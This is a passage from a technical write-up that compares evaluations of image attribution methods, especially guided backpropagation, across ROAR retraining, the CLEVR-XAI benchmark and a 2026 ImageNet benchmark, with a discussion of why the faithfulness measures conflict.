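|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Sobel edge detector | 72.89 | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 70.38 | 71.03 |
| Guided backpropagation, squared and averaged over 15 noisy copies | 69.74 | 15.53 | 62.42 |

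Guided backpropagation did worse than random scores on all three datasets when 90% of the pixels were removed. On Birdsnap, the retrained network reached 59.76% accuracy, against 38.12% for random removal. Hooker and colleagues write that guided backpropagation, the gradient and integrated gradients were worse than random at every level of removal, but their figures show that guided backpropagation was slightly better than random on all three datasets when they removed only 10%.

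The poor result at 90% is largely due to the signs of the scores. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels from the most positive to the most negative, so the last 10% to remain had the most negative scores. In a guided backpropagation picture, strongly negative scores tend to lie along edges, just as strongly positive ones do. The table fits this explanation because both ends of the ranking were more informative than a random selection. A network trained on only the highest-scoring 10% of pixels reached 71.03%, and one trained on only the lowest-scoring 10% reached 70.38%, compared with about 63.6% for a random 10%. Squaring the scores, which removes their signs, improved guided backpropagation by about 8 points at 90% removal, and all three basic methods then did slightly better than random.

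ROAR shows that removing the pixels guided backpropagation highlights lowers accuracy little more than removing pixels at random. The highlighted pixels may still be informative, because the rest of the photograph contains much of the same information. Results on CIFAR-10 are similar. In Kim and colleagues' retraining test, guided backpropagation scored almost the same as a random order. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels chosen by guided backpropagation were gone.

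The last row of the table shows that removing pixels and keeping them can give conflicting results. Averaging squared maps over noisy copies of the image moved guided backpropagation from one of the worst methods to one of the best when pixels were removed, but made it slightly worse than random when they were kept. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, reports more generally that a method can score well when the most important pixels are removed first and badly when the least important are removed first.

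Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, trace part of the inconsistency to the shape of the removed area. They removed 90% of each image in CUB-200, another collection of bird photographs, without using a network to choose the pixels. Retrained accuracy was 61.95% when they removed scattered random pixels and 5.33% when they removed one random rectangle. Removing scattered pixels leaves neighbours that show nearly the same thing, while removing a rectangle takes out whole parts of the bird. A map that marks compact regions therefore has an advantage over a speckled or line-like one, regardless of what it reveals about the network.

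They also blurred the maps of several methods, though not guided backpropagation. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. Yet it lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. Under ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to reduce such side effects, blurring improved the score in 78 of 81.

A proof in the same paper shows that maps can get a perfect ROAR score without containing any information about the network. Suppose an image has two pixels, the label equals the first, and each map correctly marks the pixel its network uses. If some networks use the second pixel, removing it leaves the label readable, so their correct maps get a bad score. If every map instead marks the first pixel, regardless of which one the network uses, the score is perfect.

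As the example shows, the basic weakness of retraining is that the new network can learn to use information the old one ignored. If a classifier recognises cats by the left ear alone, a correct map marks the left ear, but once those pixels are removed, the retrained network can use the right ear. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the class a set of pixels adds to the rest of the image, rather than which pixels the original network used.

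### Scenes in which only one object matters

Arras and colleagues built the CLEVR-XAI benchmark to test maps without changing the image or the network. It contains 10,000 computer-generated scenes, each with 3 to 10 coloured shapes on a plain grey surface, and 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object. One question is what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. If the network answers correctly, a good map should highlight that sphere and not the other shapes.

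The tested network, a Relation Network, has four convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers that combine pairs of image locations with the question. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues used two measures. Mass accuracy is the share of a map's total score that falls on the right object. Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that fall on that object, where K is the number of pixels the object covers. The table gives averages over correctly answered questions, and higher is better.

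| Method | Mass on the right object | Rank accuracy for the right object | Mass on all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| DeconvNet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Guided backpropagation did fairly well. It put 28% of its score on the empty background, but about four fifths of the rest went to the right object. On harder questions, which involve comparisons and relations between objects, it put 65% of its score on the objects the question singles out, while DeconvNet put only 17% there.

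Arras and colleagues present these results as evidence that the convergence found by Sixt and colleagues did no harm in their 12-layer network. The results are still compatible with the finding that guided backpropagation gives the same picture for every class, because the benchmark hardly tests the selector. If a scene contains a red cube and a red sphere, the questions "What colour is the cube?" and "What colour is the sphere?" have the same answer and therefore the same selector, but the correct maps differ. The difference has to come from the forward pass, where the question changes which neurons are active, and the masks carry it into guided backpropagation's map. In an ordinary image classifier, no question changes the masks, so only the selector distinguishes one class from another. The best method in the table, LRP with the z⁺ rule in every hidden layer, was among the fastest to lose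 the selector in the tests by Sixt and colleagues.

DeconvNet's low score has a similar explanation. As Arras and colleagues describe it, the network has no max pooling and therefore no switches, and DeconvNet ignores the masks. When they applied its rule to every ReLU, its accuracy was near zero. The scores in the table come from a variant that uses the gradient's rule in the fully connected layers, where the masks can add information about the scene. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about DeconvNet in networks with max pooling, where Samek and colleagues had found it useful.

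For each method, Arras and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the best version and the best of ten ways to combine the colour channels. Someone explaining a real photograph couldn't do this. The choice of version can make a large difference. With a black baseline, the mass accuracy of integrated gradients fell from 0.71 to 0.27.

A benchmark with known answers also has to assume that the network uses the intended object. The network might recognise a sphere partly by its shadow, which counts as background here. Arras and colleagues checked this by using only questions about colour, since an object's colour can be seen only on the object. Scores barely changed for the best methods and rose slightly for guided backpropagation, to 0.64.

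They suspect that ROAR produced the opposite result for guided backpropagation because its retrained networks differ too much from the original. That is plausible, but the two studies also used very different networks and images, and ROAR's treatment of signs explains part of the difference in results.

### Where the methods stand in a 2026 benchmark

Kavak and Wachinger (2026) used DeconvNet and guided backpropagation as controls in their study of integrated gradients, *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* They could run these two methods only on ResNet-50, because the methods' rules apply to ReLUs and their other network, a vision transformer, has none. The table shows their results for 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

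| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Rank accuracy (higher is better) | Similarity of maps for two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeconvNet | 0.130 | 0.093 | 0.650 | 1.000 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.134 | 0.126 | 0.743 | 0.955 |
| Gradient, with signs | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.646 | 0.381 |
| Gradient, absolute values | 0.124 | 0.162 | 0.662 | 0.474 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.656 | 0.489 |
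| Integrated gradients, 16 noise baselines | 0.040 | 0.271 | 0.709 | 0.305 |

The deletion test replaces pixels with the average colour, starting with the highest-ranked, and averages the probability of the correct class over the steps. The insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. Rank accuracy is the measure from CLEVR-XAI, except that the target here is a box that people drew around the main object.

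Guided backpropagation had the best rank accuracy of all the methods on ImageNet but one of the worst deletion scores. On photographs of pets and flowers, it was again one of the three worst methods for deletion. Kavak and Wachinger conclude that guided backpropagation and DeconvNet act as edge and foreground detectors, regardless of the class being explained.

As in the earlier segmentation test, most of these photographs have one main object, so a method that finds the object will score well even if the network uses only a small part of that object. On the pet photographs, which came with exact outlines of the animals instead of boxes, guided backpropagation had a lower rank accuracy (0.608) than the gradient's absolute values (0.645).

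The deletion scores also need some caution. Without a random order for comparison, we can't tell from Kavak and Wachinger's results whether guided backpropagation does better than chance. Kavak and Wachinger also ranked its pixels by signed scores, which had worsened its results in ROAR. For the gradient, dropping the signs raised the insertion score on the pet photographs from 0.177 to 0.396 but made the deletion score slightly worse.

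Sarpong and Commey note that researchers measure faithfulness, meaning how well an attribution reflects what the model does, in several ways that are not equivalent. But Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) prove in *DeepFaith* that ten common measures, including deletion and insertion, would all favour the same map if one map gave the best possible match between its scores and the effects of removing pixels, whichever pixels were removed.

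Redundant pixels can make such a map impossible. Suppose two pixels carry the same information, so removing either one changes nothing but removing both lowers the output by 1. If a test removes nothing, then the first pixel, then both, the drops are 0, 0 and 1. The map that best matches these drops gives all the credit to the second pixel. If the test removes the second pixel first, the opposite map matches best. Photographs contain a lot of this redundancy, as ROAR showed when networks trained on a random tenth of the pixels still classified most ImageNet images correctly.
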